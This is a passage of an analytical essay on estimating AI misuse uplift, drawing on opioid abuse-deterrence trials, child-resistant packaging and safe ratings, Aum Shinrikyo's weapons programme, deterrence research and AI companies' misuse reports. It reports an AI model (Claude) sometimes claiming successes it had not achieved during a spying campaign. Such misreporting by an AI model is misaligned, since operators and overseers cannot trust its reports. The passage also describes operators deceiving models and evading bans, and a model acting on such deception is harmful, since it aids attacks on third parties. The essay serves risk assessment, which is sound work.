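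Comparing each new model only with those already available also brings back the "boiling frog" problem of small steps that add up.

Later in August 2025, AISI published a review of current methods and open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Governments in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting public release is one of the strongest safeguards. As of June 2026, Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict release, and argues that existing tests do not give enough confidence to make that decision.

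## Tests of medicines, packaging and safes that people try to defeat

Long before AI developers offered bounties for jailbreaks, companies that sell pills, medicine bottles and safes were testing their products against people trying to get into them. The designers of each test must decide who plays the attacker, what that person knows and how long they get. Researchers also know a good deal about what real users of one painkiller did after the company made it harder to abuse.

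OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, a painkiller in the same opioid family as heroin. Each pill contains a large dose meant to last 12 hours, but people who wanted a high found they could get the whole dose at once by crushing the pill. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that is hard to crush or dissolve.

### Four stages of testing

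The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later published advice on testing such products. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) describes three stages before a pill goes on sale and one afterwards:

1. Laboratory staff try to defeat the pill's protection, using both simple and sophisticated methods.
2. Volunteers take the pill, intact and tampered with, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how quickly.
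3. Experienced recreational users take the tampered pill and rate how much they like it.
4. After the pill goes on sale, researchers track whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall.

The first stage resembles expert red-teaming. The staff know the pill's chemistry and the methods available to users, and FDA suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would defeat the pill. Staff can stop once they have defeated it. A patient's body has to be able to absorb the drug, so FDA doesn't expect any pill to be impossible to abuse, and staff therefore also record how much effort it took to defeat.

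The second and third stages then use whichever method released the most opioid. Because skilled staff have already done the tampering, a participant who makes little effort cannot make the pill look safer than it is. Switching off the safety classifiers in the biology trial served a similar purpose.

### Trials with recreational users

In the third stage, each participant normally takes the new pill, an ordinary version of the same opioid and a placebo at different times, in random order. Where possible, neither the participants nor the staff know which is which. The FDA recommends recruiting people who already use opioids recreationally and have experience with the method of abuse being tested, such as snorting.

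A preliminary phase screens out anyone who cannot reliably tell the ordinary opioid from the placebo. The Coronary Drug Project screened for men who would follow instructions, whereas these trials screen for people who can judge the product. This screening makes a real difference between pills easier to detect with a small group, but FDA reports that about 10% of participants who pass it later give the placebo a score above 65 out of 100.

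Participants mark their liking on a scale where 50 is neutral. Let $\mu_C$, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_P$ be the average peak scores for the ordinary opioid, the tampered new pill and the placebo. The trial first has to show that participants noticed the ordinary drug:

$$\mu_C - \mu_P > 15$$

Then it has to show that they liked the new pill less, by a margin that the company chose in advance:

$$\mu_C - \mu_T > \delta^*(\mu_C - 50)$$

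Here $\delta^*$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the ordinary opioid scores 85 and $\delta^*$ is 0.3, the new pill must score at least 10.5 points lower, with enough data to make chance an unlikely explanation.

A company can also analyze participants individually, to test whether more than half of them liked the new pill less by at least that fraction. In a trial of a hundred people, a pill could pass even if a third of them liked it almost as much as the ordinary one. Those people are presumably the most likely to keep abusing it, so an average or a majority can hide the users who matter most, as in an uplift study.

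The main analysis also counts only people who finish the trial. In most trials this would bring back the problems of a per-protocol comparison. The risk is smaller here because every finisher has tried every product, so researchers still compare each person with themselves. But the result may not hold for people who dropped out.

For ethical reasons, these trials mostly leave out the people with the strongest motive. FDA advises against recruiting anyone seeking treatment, since taking part might cause a relapse, and generally against recruiting people physically dependent on opioids. Someone in withdrawal might accept a much less pleasant pill than an occasional user would. Even so, these trials come closer to the real population of misusers than a trial of AI misuse can.

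### Why testing continues after sale

The FDA requires follow-up studies for every opioid whose label claims that it deters abuse. It acknowledged in 2015 that it had limited data on how well tests done before sale predict what happens afterward. It was also concerned that users would learn to defeat the new pills, in which case the company might have to change the label.

Another concern was that if a pill was hard to snort but easy to inject, some people might start injecting it, which carries a greater risk of spreading infectious diseases. FDA therefore wants follow-up studies to measure each method of abuse separately as well as total abuse. In its guidance on generic drugs, FDA also noted that people might seek out a generic version if it was easier to abuse than the original.

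The label has to reflect these limits. In April 2013, FDA allowed Purdue to claim that the new OxyContin was expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injection. *Protocol*, the published plan for a study of opioid overdoses, notes that people could still abuse the pill by snorting, injecting or swallowing it. According to FDA, no technology had yet proved able to deter people from swallowing several intact pills, the most common form of opioid abuse.

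### What users did after 2010

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) report in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that a national household survey recorded a fall of about 40% in OxyContin misuse between 2010 and 2014, after the new pill came out.

Some users looked for ways around the protection. *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* examined 5,677 online posts about the new pill over about three years and found 825 that mentioned a way of defeating it and 498 that gave evidence that a method worked. Such posts generally became rarer over time. The decline might mean that the pill resisted most attempts, but users who had moved on to another drug would also have stopped posting.

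Many had moved on to heroin. In one survey of people in treatment, a third of 153 OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of them chose heroin. Nationally, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after changing little for a decade.

Heroin deaths might have risen at that time for other reasons, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. If the new pill caused the rise, heroin deaths should have grown most where most people had been misusing the old one. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The researchers estimated

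$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t M_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

where $Y_{st}$ is the heroin death rate in state $s$ and year $t$, and $M_s$ is the state's rate of misuse before the change. The term $\alpha_s$ absorbs lasting differences between states, $\gamma_t$ absorbs anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimates of $\delta_t$ show how much more heroin deaths had changed in states with high misuse than in states with low misuse.

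$\delta_t$ was close to zero until 2010, then rose sharply and kept rising. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or 2.8 to 3.6 more after various adjustments. Using the 2.2 estimate, the change of pill would have added about two more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois. Total overdose deaths did not change detectably.

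Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used the timing instead. They fitted separate trends before and after each possible turning point between 2009 and 2011 and looked for the date that gave the best fit.

| Measure | Most likely turning point | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone shipments | July to September 2010 | Yes |
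| Oxycodone prescriptions | August 2010 | Yes |
| Recreational use of painkillers | April to June 2010 | No |
| Medical treatment for heroin poisoning | September 2010 | No |
| Heroin deaths | September 2010 | Yes |

None of the seven other opioids that the government tracked showed a clear downturn in the same quarter, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely cause. When Evans and colleagues combined heroin deaths with deaths from other opioids, they found no evidence that the total fell. They describe each prevented opioid death as being replaced by a heroin death.

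Overdose deaths can stay the same even if most people who stop misusing a painkiller never use heroin, because heroin is more dangerous. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of recreational painkiller users die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If 1,000 people stopped misusing painkillers and 300 of them moved to heroin, the expected number of deaths would still be 1.5 a year, even if the other 700 gave up drugs entirely.

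### Objections to the estimates

Some medical researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause of the heroin epidemic. Compton and colleagues pointed out in a 2016 review that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so abruptly in 2010.

Another possible explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is Florida's crackdown on clinics known as pill mills. In 2009, a quarter of all oxycodone shipments went to Florida, where these clinics sold opioids to visitors from much of the eastern United States. The authorities then closed many of them. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose by a factor of 4.5 in states whose residents used the clinics and 3.5 in the others. They conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the rise in the first group.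 The crackdown's most effective measures also came into force in the second half of 2011, a year after heroin deaths began to climb.

Fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, cannot explain the start of the rise either, because it became common in heroin only from about 2013. But it makes later deaths hard to interpret, so Evans and colleagues left the years from 2013 out of their main comparison of states. Doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids, and *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, notes that this may itself have pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl.

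The data have weaknesses too. Alpert and colleagues relied on people's own reports of illegal drug use, and 20% to 25% of death certificates for drug poisoning do not name a drug. Deaths from prescription opioids had already been growing faster in states with high misuse, so it is harder to estimate how much the new pill reduced those deaths than how much it increased heroin deaths.

I think the evidence that some people switched to heroin is strong, because two methods date the change to the same time and the rise was largest where the theory predicts. The evidence that the deaths cancelled out exactly is weaker. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that the combined death rate had stayed on its old path, but their test could also have missed a real improvement. In states where people used a lot of oxycodone but had little access to heroin, the combined rate grew more slowly after 2010.

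The long-term effect might also be better, since a pill that is less attractive to abuse may lead fewer people into addiction. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this would prevent 120 deaths a year in the long run. They also think the total number of people misusing opioids has probably fallen, because there were about ten times as many painkiller misusers as heroin users.

### What a product trial cannot see

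Suppose a participant in a third-stage trial hates the new pill and gives it a score of 20. The researchers record a success. They do not learn that the participant would buy heroin the following week, because they do not offer heroin and the trial ends before anyone has to find a replacement. More motivated participants, a larger sample or more skilful tampering would not reveal this.

According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, drug-policy experts call the general problem the balloon effect, because pressure in one place makes it reappear elsewhere. Alpert suggests in the summary that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug.

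Even follow-up after sale can miss people switching to other drugs if researchers look only at the product. In its 2015 guidance, the FDA asks for studies of how a new pill affects the abuse of other opioid products. But it also lists the availability of other drugs among the outside influences that researchers should separate from the pill's own effect. That separation is sensible for deciding whether the pill works as designed, but the move to other drugs is part of the pill's effect on deaths.

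Similarly, a red team that attacks one company's AI model does not learn how many misusers would give up on it and use another. Switching could do less harm than it did with opioids, because the replacement for OxyContin was deadlier, whereas the most weakly protected AI models are often less capable than the best commercial ones. A safeguard's effect therefore depends partly on how capable the next available model is, which the company that built the safeguard does not control.

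### Medicine bottles and children

The FDA avoids calling pills "tamper-resistant" because packaging rules already use that term. The rules for child-resistant medicine packaging rely on a test in which children aged between three and a half and about four and a quarter try to open the package.

Under the US federal rule, testers give the package to children in pairs and ask them to open it. After five minutes, a tester opens a package in front of any child who has failed, without explaining how, and tells the children they may use their teeth. The children then have another five minutes. With a full panel of 200 children, the package passes if at least 85% fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still have not opened it by the end.

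The first period tests whether children can work out how to open the package, and the second tests whether they can open it after a demonstration. The second result is more realistic, because a child at home may have watched a parent open the same bottle every morning. AI red-teamers could similarly measure how long a person takes to find a jailbreak, and then how long the same person takes after seeing one that works.

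The rule also requires that at least 90% of a panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 be able to use the package. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could pass the children's test with a bottle that nobody can open. An AI safeguard that refuses too many harmless questions similarly blocks people it is not meant to stop.

Under the law, child-resistant packaging must be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but it need not keep every child out. A package can pass even if 40 of the 200 children tested open it. If three children in a family each had an independent one-in-five chance of opening a bottle, the chance that at least one would open it would be about 49%.

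### Minutes on a safe

Experienced testers attack safes with a specified class of tools under a standard from the American testing company UL. They can study a safe's construction beforehand, so they do not waste time looking for weak points. The safe earns its rating if they fail to get in within a set number of minutes, such as 15 or 30. The clock stops when they pause to rest, change tools or discuss what to try next.

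A burglar would probably take considerably longer than the rating, because he is likely to know less than the testers and has to stop to think. But the rating does not apply if he brings heavier tools or takes the safe away to open later. The buyer can compare the rated time with how long a guard would take to arrive, much as the safety case by Clymer and colleagues compares the delay from AI safeguards with misusers' patience. The rating does not estimate how likely a burglary is.

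| | Opioid pill, before sale | Child-resistant package | Burglary-resistant safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Laboratory staff, then recreational users who rate the result | Children aged three and a half to four and a quarter | Experienced testers |
| Information | Chemistry of the pill and users' known methods | None at first, then one demonstration | Construction of the safe |
| Time | Until staff defeat the pill or run out of relevant methods | Five minutes, then five more | A fixed number of working minutes |
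| Claim if it passes | Expected to deter certain kinds of abuse | Difficult for most young children to open | Resists specified tools for the stated time |

The testers set the attacker's skill, knowledge and time in advance, so none of these claims depends on guessing how motivated a real attacker would be. The buyer or regulator has to judge whether a real attacker would exceed those limits. Reports of AI red-teaming would be easier to compare if they also stated these limits.

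### Where the comparison with AI fails

A safe or a pill stays the same after the test. The FDA asks companies to run the laboratory tests on the exact version they intend to sell, and a pill bought two years later has the same protection. A rating for an AI safeguard could expire within months, as the changes to Fable 5 showed. But an AI company can strengthen the protection without replacing anything customers own, which a safe maker cannot do.

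The old version of a medicine also runs out after its maker stops shipping it, while copies of an open-weight model do not. The original OxyContin made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011, after Purdue had stopped shipping it, and 0.6% by December, as pharmacies used up their stock.

These tests also cover much narrower tasks than AI tests do. A child either opens the bottle or does not, and testers can list the few ways people take a pill. A general AI system can help with thousands of harmful tasks, including some the testers have not thought of, and a misuser can divide one task among several systems. A rating of 30 minutes against a specified set of tools has a clear meaning for a steel door. For a rating of an AI system to be similarly clear, testers would have to specify the questions, the form of help that counts as success and the other models the attacker may use.

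Follow-up after sale is the hardest part of these tests to copy for AI. Researchers could date the rise in heroin deaths to a single month because so many people died, more than 10,000 in 2014 alone. Follow-up might also work for common crimes such as fraud, if enough victims report them, but attacks that kill thousands of people are far too rare. If an AI system doubled the expected number of such attacks from one every 20 years to one every ten, the chance of none in the following decade would be about 37%, compared with 61% if the system had made no difference. A regulator could therefore learn very little from ten years without an attack. One attack would also be weak evidence, since the chance of at least one in that decade would be 39% even without the system.

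## Secrecy, detection and punishment in real misuse

Researchers learn little from counting attacks that hardly ever happen, but they know a good deal about how one group prepared. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, began work on biological weapons in 1990. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme from letters and 25 interviews, many with members who had been sentenced to death. The head of the biological programme refused to talk to them. The others had reason to say they had only followed orders, but Danzig and colleagues found them fairly candid about their own part.

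Volunteers in an AI trial work legally, with equipment the researchers supply, and can leave whenever they like, whereas Aum's members had to hide what they bought and where they worked, could consult almost nobody, and could not safely leave.

### Money and staff without expertise

Aum had plenty of people and money. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek's English account of the same research, puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which none of its candidates won a seat. The United Nations later valued its main chemical plant and contents at $30 million. About 100 members worked there, but the plant never reached its intended output.

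Danzig and colleagues conclude that all of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, as did many of its chemical ones. The cult kept returning to its weapons work for five years despite accidents, breakdowns and several changes of plan.

Zhang's profile of a threat actor has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Aum would score highly on money and time but much lower on knowledge of biology. A developer that described its threat actor only as "well-resourced" would miss that difference. Zhang does not list fear of being caught as a separate attribute, although it shaped much of what the cult did.

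A company that needs a microbiologist can advertise for one, but Aum chose from the believers it trusted. It put a man trained in virology in charge of its biological programme, although the work involved bacteria. Danzig and colleagues attribute his position largely to his religious standing and success in raising money. The cult's most capable chemist had a low rank, and says his superiors made him use a worse method than his own.

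Aum's leaders also struggled to find out why an attack had failed. The head of the biological programme blamed the equipment, while others suspected that the material was harmless. An independent expert might have settled the question, but asking one would have exposed the programme. In Yin and colleagues' model of repeated attempts, people improve only if they can see which parts of the last attempt worked, and Aum often could not.

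An AI system might have helped with this, since it can give a second opinion without becoming a witness as a human adviser would. But its advice would have depended on what the members told it, and they did not know which of their own observations to trust.

### How secrecy damages the work

Aum avoided legitimate suppliers when it feared a purchase could be traced. It built equipment that it could have bought, and much of it broke down. Danzig and colleagues think secrecy was only part of the reason, since the cult also wanted to be self-sufficient and believed that making things was quicker and cheaper.

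The chain of command caused further mistakes. Members treated Asahara's orders as divine, so few argued with deadlines they could not meet. Before one attack in 1993, a member warned that the vehicle would catch fire. His superior ignored him, and the vehicle caught fire during the attack, forcing the crew to flee. Members' obedience had also made the programme easy to start, because Asahara could assign money and people to it without persuading anyone.

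Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has studied bioweapons programmes run by states and terrorist groups. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that secrecy significantly hinders covert programmes because it restricts the spread of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and from one another instead of from books. She finds the same constraints in Aum and South Africa's state programme as in larger ones.

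A reviewer in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarises her as arguing that secrecy, rigid planning and political interference in the Soviet programme led staff to focus on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The programme still produced biological agents on an enormous scale. The American programme suffered more from poor coordination and low priority. A state can therefore keep going despite losses from secrecy that would stop a small group, and openness within a programme does not guarantee that it is well run.

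Danzig and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They expect other terrorist groups to face Aum's dilemma, in which a small trusted circle protects the secret but lacks the skills. A group with government backing, or one that already had many trained biologists among its members, would have more staff and better access to outside experts.

Aum is a single, unusual case. Its members believed in science-fiction weapons and once visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the Danzig research, thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a future group might do better without help from AI.

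### Accomplices

Aum kept its accomplices partly by making it dangerous to leave. In 1989 its leaders had a member killed because he wanted to quit and knew that the cult had covered up an accidental death. Later that year, senior members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Within days an aide read the killers the law they had broken, which carried the death penalty.

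Bleek argues that shared guilt made it hard for the inner circle to consider leaving. About a dozen of them carried out the crimes in person, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were working on. The chemist says his superiors first told him the work was to defend the cult against an attack.

These methods did not remove the risk. One of the lawyer's killers ran off with $1.5 million of the cult's money and later asked to keep some of it in exchange for his silence.

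A group therefore cannot treat extra members as free attempts. In the earlier calculation, 20 people who each had a 5% chance of success had a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. Suppose that each member also has a 3% chance of giving the plan away, and that any leak stops the whole group. If leaks and successes are independent, the chance of success for a group of $n$ people is

$$\big[1-(1-p)^n\big](1-\ell)^n$$

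where $p$ is each person's chance of success and $\ell$ is each person's chance of leaking.

| People in the group | At least one success, ignoring leaks | Allowing for leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% |
| 40 | 87% | 26% |

Beyond about 20 people, each new recruit adds more risk than help. If AI doubled each person's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a group of five would have a 35% chance, which is the highest a group of any size could reach without AI. A trial would show the doubling but not that the group needed 15 fewer accomplices.

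AI could replace accomplices for some advice, translation, planning and programming, but it cannot carry equipment or keep watch. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI can replace the advice. According to George Mason University (2024), she argues that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that people need new expertise to solve. The large gap between AI's effect on written biology questions and its effect in the laboratory fits her view. The case for replacement is much stronger in computer crime, where an agent can do most of the work.

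### Police who disrupted a programme they had not discovered

The Japanese police missed many chances to stop Aum. Relatives found one of the cult's badges at the murdered lawyer's home, but by the time the police came to question Asahara, 16 days after the killings, he was in Germany. When the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, the police focused on a local resident who had weedkiller at home. Danzig and colleagues link these failures to the low priority Japan gave terrorism at the time, its fragmented police forces and the wide freedom it allowed religious bodies.

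Even this weak attention did considerable damage to the programme:

| What happened | How the cult responded |
|---|---|
| Police arrested three senior members over a land purchase in October 1990 | It expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992 |
| Neighbours complained about a smell in 1993 and officials visited | It stopped work at the site and moved to the countryside |
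| A newspaper reported chemical traces near its compound in January 1995 | It spent about two months destroying stocks and hiding evidence |
| Police planned a raid for 22 March 1995 | It learned of the plan and attacked the subway two days earlier |

The officers who made the 1990 arrests knew nothing about the weapons. The three men they arrested spent about 50 days in custody, and the legal disputes that followed took up the time of leaders who were also running the weapons programme. So few people were trusted with the work that any distraction slowed it.

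The planned raid in 1995 provoked an attack that might not otherwise have happened that week, but it also forced the cult to prepare in a hurry and use much weaker material than it had in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues think a fully prepared attack would have killed far more people. The police had been slow to act because Japan had no law against making poison gas, so evidence of production was not enough for a prosecution.

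An eight-week or eight-hour trial cannot show how the risk of discovery grows over months of work. If a group has a constant chance $h$ of discovery each month, its chance of working undisturbed for $T$ months is $(1-h)^T$. At 5% a month, this is 54% over one year and 29% over two. An AI system that cut the work from two years to one would therefore nearly double the group's chance of finishing undiscovered, even if it did not improve the final result. Trials sometimes record speed, as RAND's hacking trial did, but nobody is trying to catch the participants, so they don't measure this benefit of working faster.

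### Certainty of arrest and severity of punishment

Fear of the consequences is one reason many people who might consider a crime never attempt it. Criminologists call this effect *deterrence*. In his research review *Deterrence*, Nagin distinguishes it from *incapacitation*, which prevents crime by keeping an offender locked up. Aum's leaders were locked up for 50 days in 1990, and the work stopped, although nothing suggests they had become less willing to do it.

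Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, goes further and calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Nagin bases his judgement about severity on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
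| Weisburd and colleagues | An imminent threat of a short jail term for unpaid fines, tested in a randomised trial | Many more people paid |
| Helland and Tabarrok | A very long sentence for a third serious conviction in California | Arrests about 20% lower |
| Raphael and Ludwig | Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Lee and McCrary | Adult penalties from age 18 in Florida | A very small drop, easily due to chance |
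| Hjalmarsson | Adult penalties, as young men perceived them | Expected risk of jail up 5.2 points, but no convincing change in behaviour |

Nagin reads these results as evidence that a short sentence deters some people but adding years to a long one deters few more. The punishment in the fines experiment was mild but nearly certain, so the experiment does not show that certain detection deters people without any punishment.

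Part of the explanation is that arrest is costly in itself. An arrested person may lose a job, friends or standing in the community whatever the court decides. Let $d$ be the chance of arrest, $I$ the informal cost of an arrest and $S$ the cost of the sentence. If every arrest leads to a sentence, the expected cost is

$$d\,(I+S)$$

With $d$ at 10%, $I$ at 60 and $S$ at 40, this comes to 10. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 20, but doubling the sentence raises it only to 14. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that people know their real chance of arrest. Tyler (2024) reviews research on people's own estimates of risk and finds that these estimates often, but not always, influence rule-breaking. Tyler ranks the speed of punishment after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, since a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with.

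This matters to uplift because AI can change the number of people who try. Suppose that a person values success at 200, has other costs of 5 and faces the expected cost of 10 above. He will try only if his chance of success is above 7.5%. If AI raises his chance from 5% to 10%, he will try. If using AI also doubles his chance of arrest, his expected costs rise from 15 to 25 and he won't. A trial would find the same doubling of success in both cases, because its participants face no risk of arrest.

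### Does this apply to believers?

Someone devoted to a cause may value success so highly that no realistic punishment would deter them. If the person above valued success at 10,000 instead of 200, even a 5% chance would be worth 500 to him, against a cost of 15. Informal costs may also disappear or reverse, because a group member who has cut off his family and lives among fellow believers may gain respect from an arrest. Most of Nagin's evidence concerns ordinary offenders, so applying it to people devoted to a cause would require further support.

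Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the prospect of punishment reduced Aum's commitment to its weapons. This could be because believers cannot be deterred, or because Aum's leaders thought they were unlikely to be caught. They had good reason to think so, since the cult had got away with several murders by the end of 1989. Danzig and colleagues mention lax policing, irresponsibility and religious conviction as possible explanations and do not choose between them.

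Bleek argues that the lack of any response to early crimes emboldened Asahara, and that firm action against a group's first crimes may make later and worse ones less likely. The death penalty may even have been counterproductive, because it gave members who had taken part in a murder a strong reason to protect the group.

To avoid being caught, the cult gave up convenient suppliers, moved sites and destroyed its stocks when it expected a search. The risk of detection changed its methods but not its aims, and the changed methods contributed to its failures. For a determined group, the probability of detection may matter mainly because it causes such delays and compromises. Severe sentences would do little to cause them.

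An attacker who works alone, outside any closed community, may be easier to deter. He has no one to reinforce his beliefs and may still have a job and a family to lose. He also has no accomplices who might inform on him, so the police are less likely to hear about him. An AI adviser would remove the most risk for this kind of attacker.

### What AI companies catch

Companies that run AI systems can see some misuse directly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. Anthropic judged that such an operation would otherwise have needed a team. This is the clearest reported example of AI replacing accomplices, but the report comes from the company that sells Claude Code and has no comparison group.

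In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Claude sometimes reported successes it had not achieved, so they had to check its results.

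Unlike the novices whom most uplift trials recruit, the spies had a state's backing, chose their own targets and built their own system around the model. AI probably let them work faster and with fewer people, since a state can hire skilled hackers without it. A trial that gave novices a chatbot for eight hours could provide very little evidence about those gains.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it found them and warned victims and the authorities. The bans could not prevent the group from continuing with another company's model or one it ran itself.

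OpenAI's reports show that some banned users return. In June 2025 the company described an Iranian influence operation as "recidivist" because OpenAI had banned some of its accounts the year before. The same report described a Russian-speaking malware developer who kept opening new accounts and abandoning old ones. Between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks. It found that most were using AI to speed up methods they already had.

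Some misusers open new accounts after being banned. This is rare in trials, where a participant who loses access has no reason to come back. It also means that a count of bans can overstate how many people were stopped, since one person may have opened ten banned accounts and still be using another.

Using an AI service can also expose a misuser. Google reported in November 2025 that Iranian hackers had asked its Gemini model for help with a program and in doing so had revealed the address of a server they controlled. Google, which was looking for them, used this information to disrupt their campaign. Aum's leaders had avoided suppliers for fear of leaving a traceable record, which these hackers did by using Gemini.

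### Only those who are caught

These reports describe detected misusers, who may differ a great deal from those who were not detected. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose assessing misuse in three stages: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether people use it for that purpose in practice. They warn of selection effects at the third stage, because researchers are trying to observe behaviour that people want to hide. They still consider such observation useful because it gives evidence of intent and can suggest what to test next.

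Suppose 1,000 people misuse a system. Of these, 900 are careless and have a 50% chance of detection, while 100 are careful and have a 5% chance.

| | Careless | Careful | Share who are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misusers | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Those the company detects | 450 | 5 | 1% |

A company that took its 455 detected misusers as typical would conclude that almost no misusers are careful. If the careful ones are also the most capable, its reports would understate how much AI helps them.

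Persistence could bias the sample of detected users in the opposite direction. Someone who sends thousands of requests gives the company more chances to notice him than someone who asks two questions and gives up. Detected users may therefore be more persistent than the average misuser but worse at hiding. Most of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed had misused Claude Code, perhaps partly because an agent's long sessions are easier to recognise as an attack than a few questions to a chatbot.

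The reports also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where companies cannot observe them, and people who considered misuse but decided against it because they expected to be caught. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they are more likely to publish striking cases than dull ones. A rise in published cases may therefore come from more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

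The reports also lack a control arm, because Anthropic could see what the spies did with Claude but not what they would have done without it. A detected case shows that a particular kind of person will use AI for a particular crime, which no trial can do, but it gives only a rough idea of how much the AI helped.

### The effect on uplift

The need for secrecy lowers the chance of success with or without AI, so trials in which nobody has to hide probably overstate both success rates. The effect of secrecy on uplift depends on how AI changes the time a project takes, the number of people who know about it and the records it leaves.

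The next table combines the earlier calculation about monthly discovery with an invented trial in which AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. The table assumes that a group needs 24 months without AI and 12 with it, and that discovery ends the project.

| | Monthly chance of discovery | Chance of staying hidden | Overall success | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5% | 29% | 2.9% | 1.0 |
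| AI, no extra exposure | 5% | 54% | 10.8% | 3.7 |
| AI, exposure doubled | 10% | 28% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| AI, exposure four times as high | 20% | 7% | 1.4% | 0.5 |

The trial's ratio is 2.0 throughout, but it understates the uplift if AI saves time without attracting attention. If a company watches closely and reports what it finds, the same help could leave the group worse off than without AI.

Few misusers would accept having their requests recorded if they knew about it. A cautious person would ask fewer questions, disguise what he wanted or avoid the AI system altogether, each of which would reduce the help he got. Participants in a trial also know that their requests are recorded, but they have no reason to hold anything back. The measured uplift may therefore be higher than what a misuser who fears being recorded would get.

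Working without AI, as the control arm does, also leaves records. Search engines, online shops and forums keep data, and a human adviser may go to the police. Monitoring lowers uplift only if using AI exposes a person more than the alternative would. Asking a chatbot could well be safer than asking a former colleague, particularly if nobody reviews the conversation or the company has no grounds for suspicion.

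A misuser can avoid a company's records by running an open-weight model, though the police may find traces if they seize the machine. If the model gave the same help, the group would move from one of the lower rows to the second. If it were weaker, and raised success only from 10% to 12% while still halving the time, overall success would be 6.5%, slightly better than the 5.6% from the stronger model with doubled exposure. A misuser who cared about secrecy might therefore reasonably choose the weaker model.

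## Trial designs that allow for effort, selection and adaptation

Researchers who run uplift studies know that their volunteers differ from misusers. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had experience of these studies and interviewed 16 of them. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which dealt at least partly with what AI could do for an attacker. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so a study's result depends on how well its pay, tasks and instructions get students or professionals to behave like attackers. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study asked who would care about the uplift if the tasks were unrealistic.

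The interviewees also raised three problems described earlier: safeguards that change during a study, secret use of AI in control arms, and null results that cover only one route to an attack.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of 110 participants (55 per arm in a trial with two equal arms) and a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about the trials that companies run themselves.

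### Paying for success

The most direct way to find out whether effort matters is to vary it. Researchers can randomly assign participants to four groups, with or without AI and with either ordinary hourly pay or hourly pay plus a large bonus for finishing the task. The bonus is *success-contingent pay*, because participants who attend every session but fail the task do not receive it.

Researchers in neighbouring fields already use incentives in their studies. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI help and found that 36 used incentives for a stated purpose, such as simulating real stakes. Some compared high bonuses with low ones.

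Suppose that such a trial has these results:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
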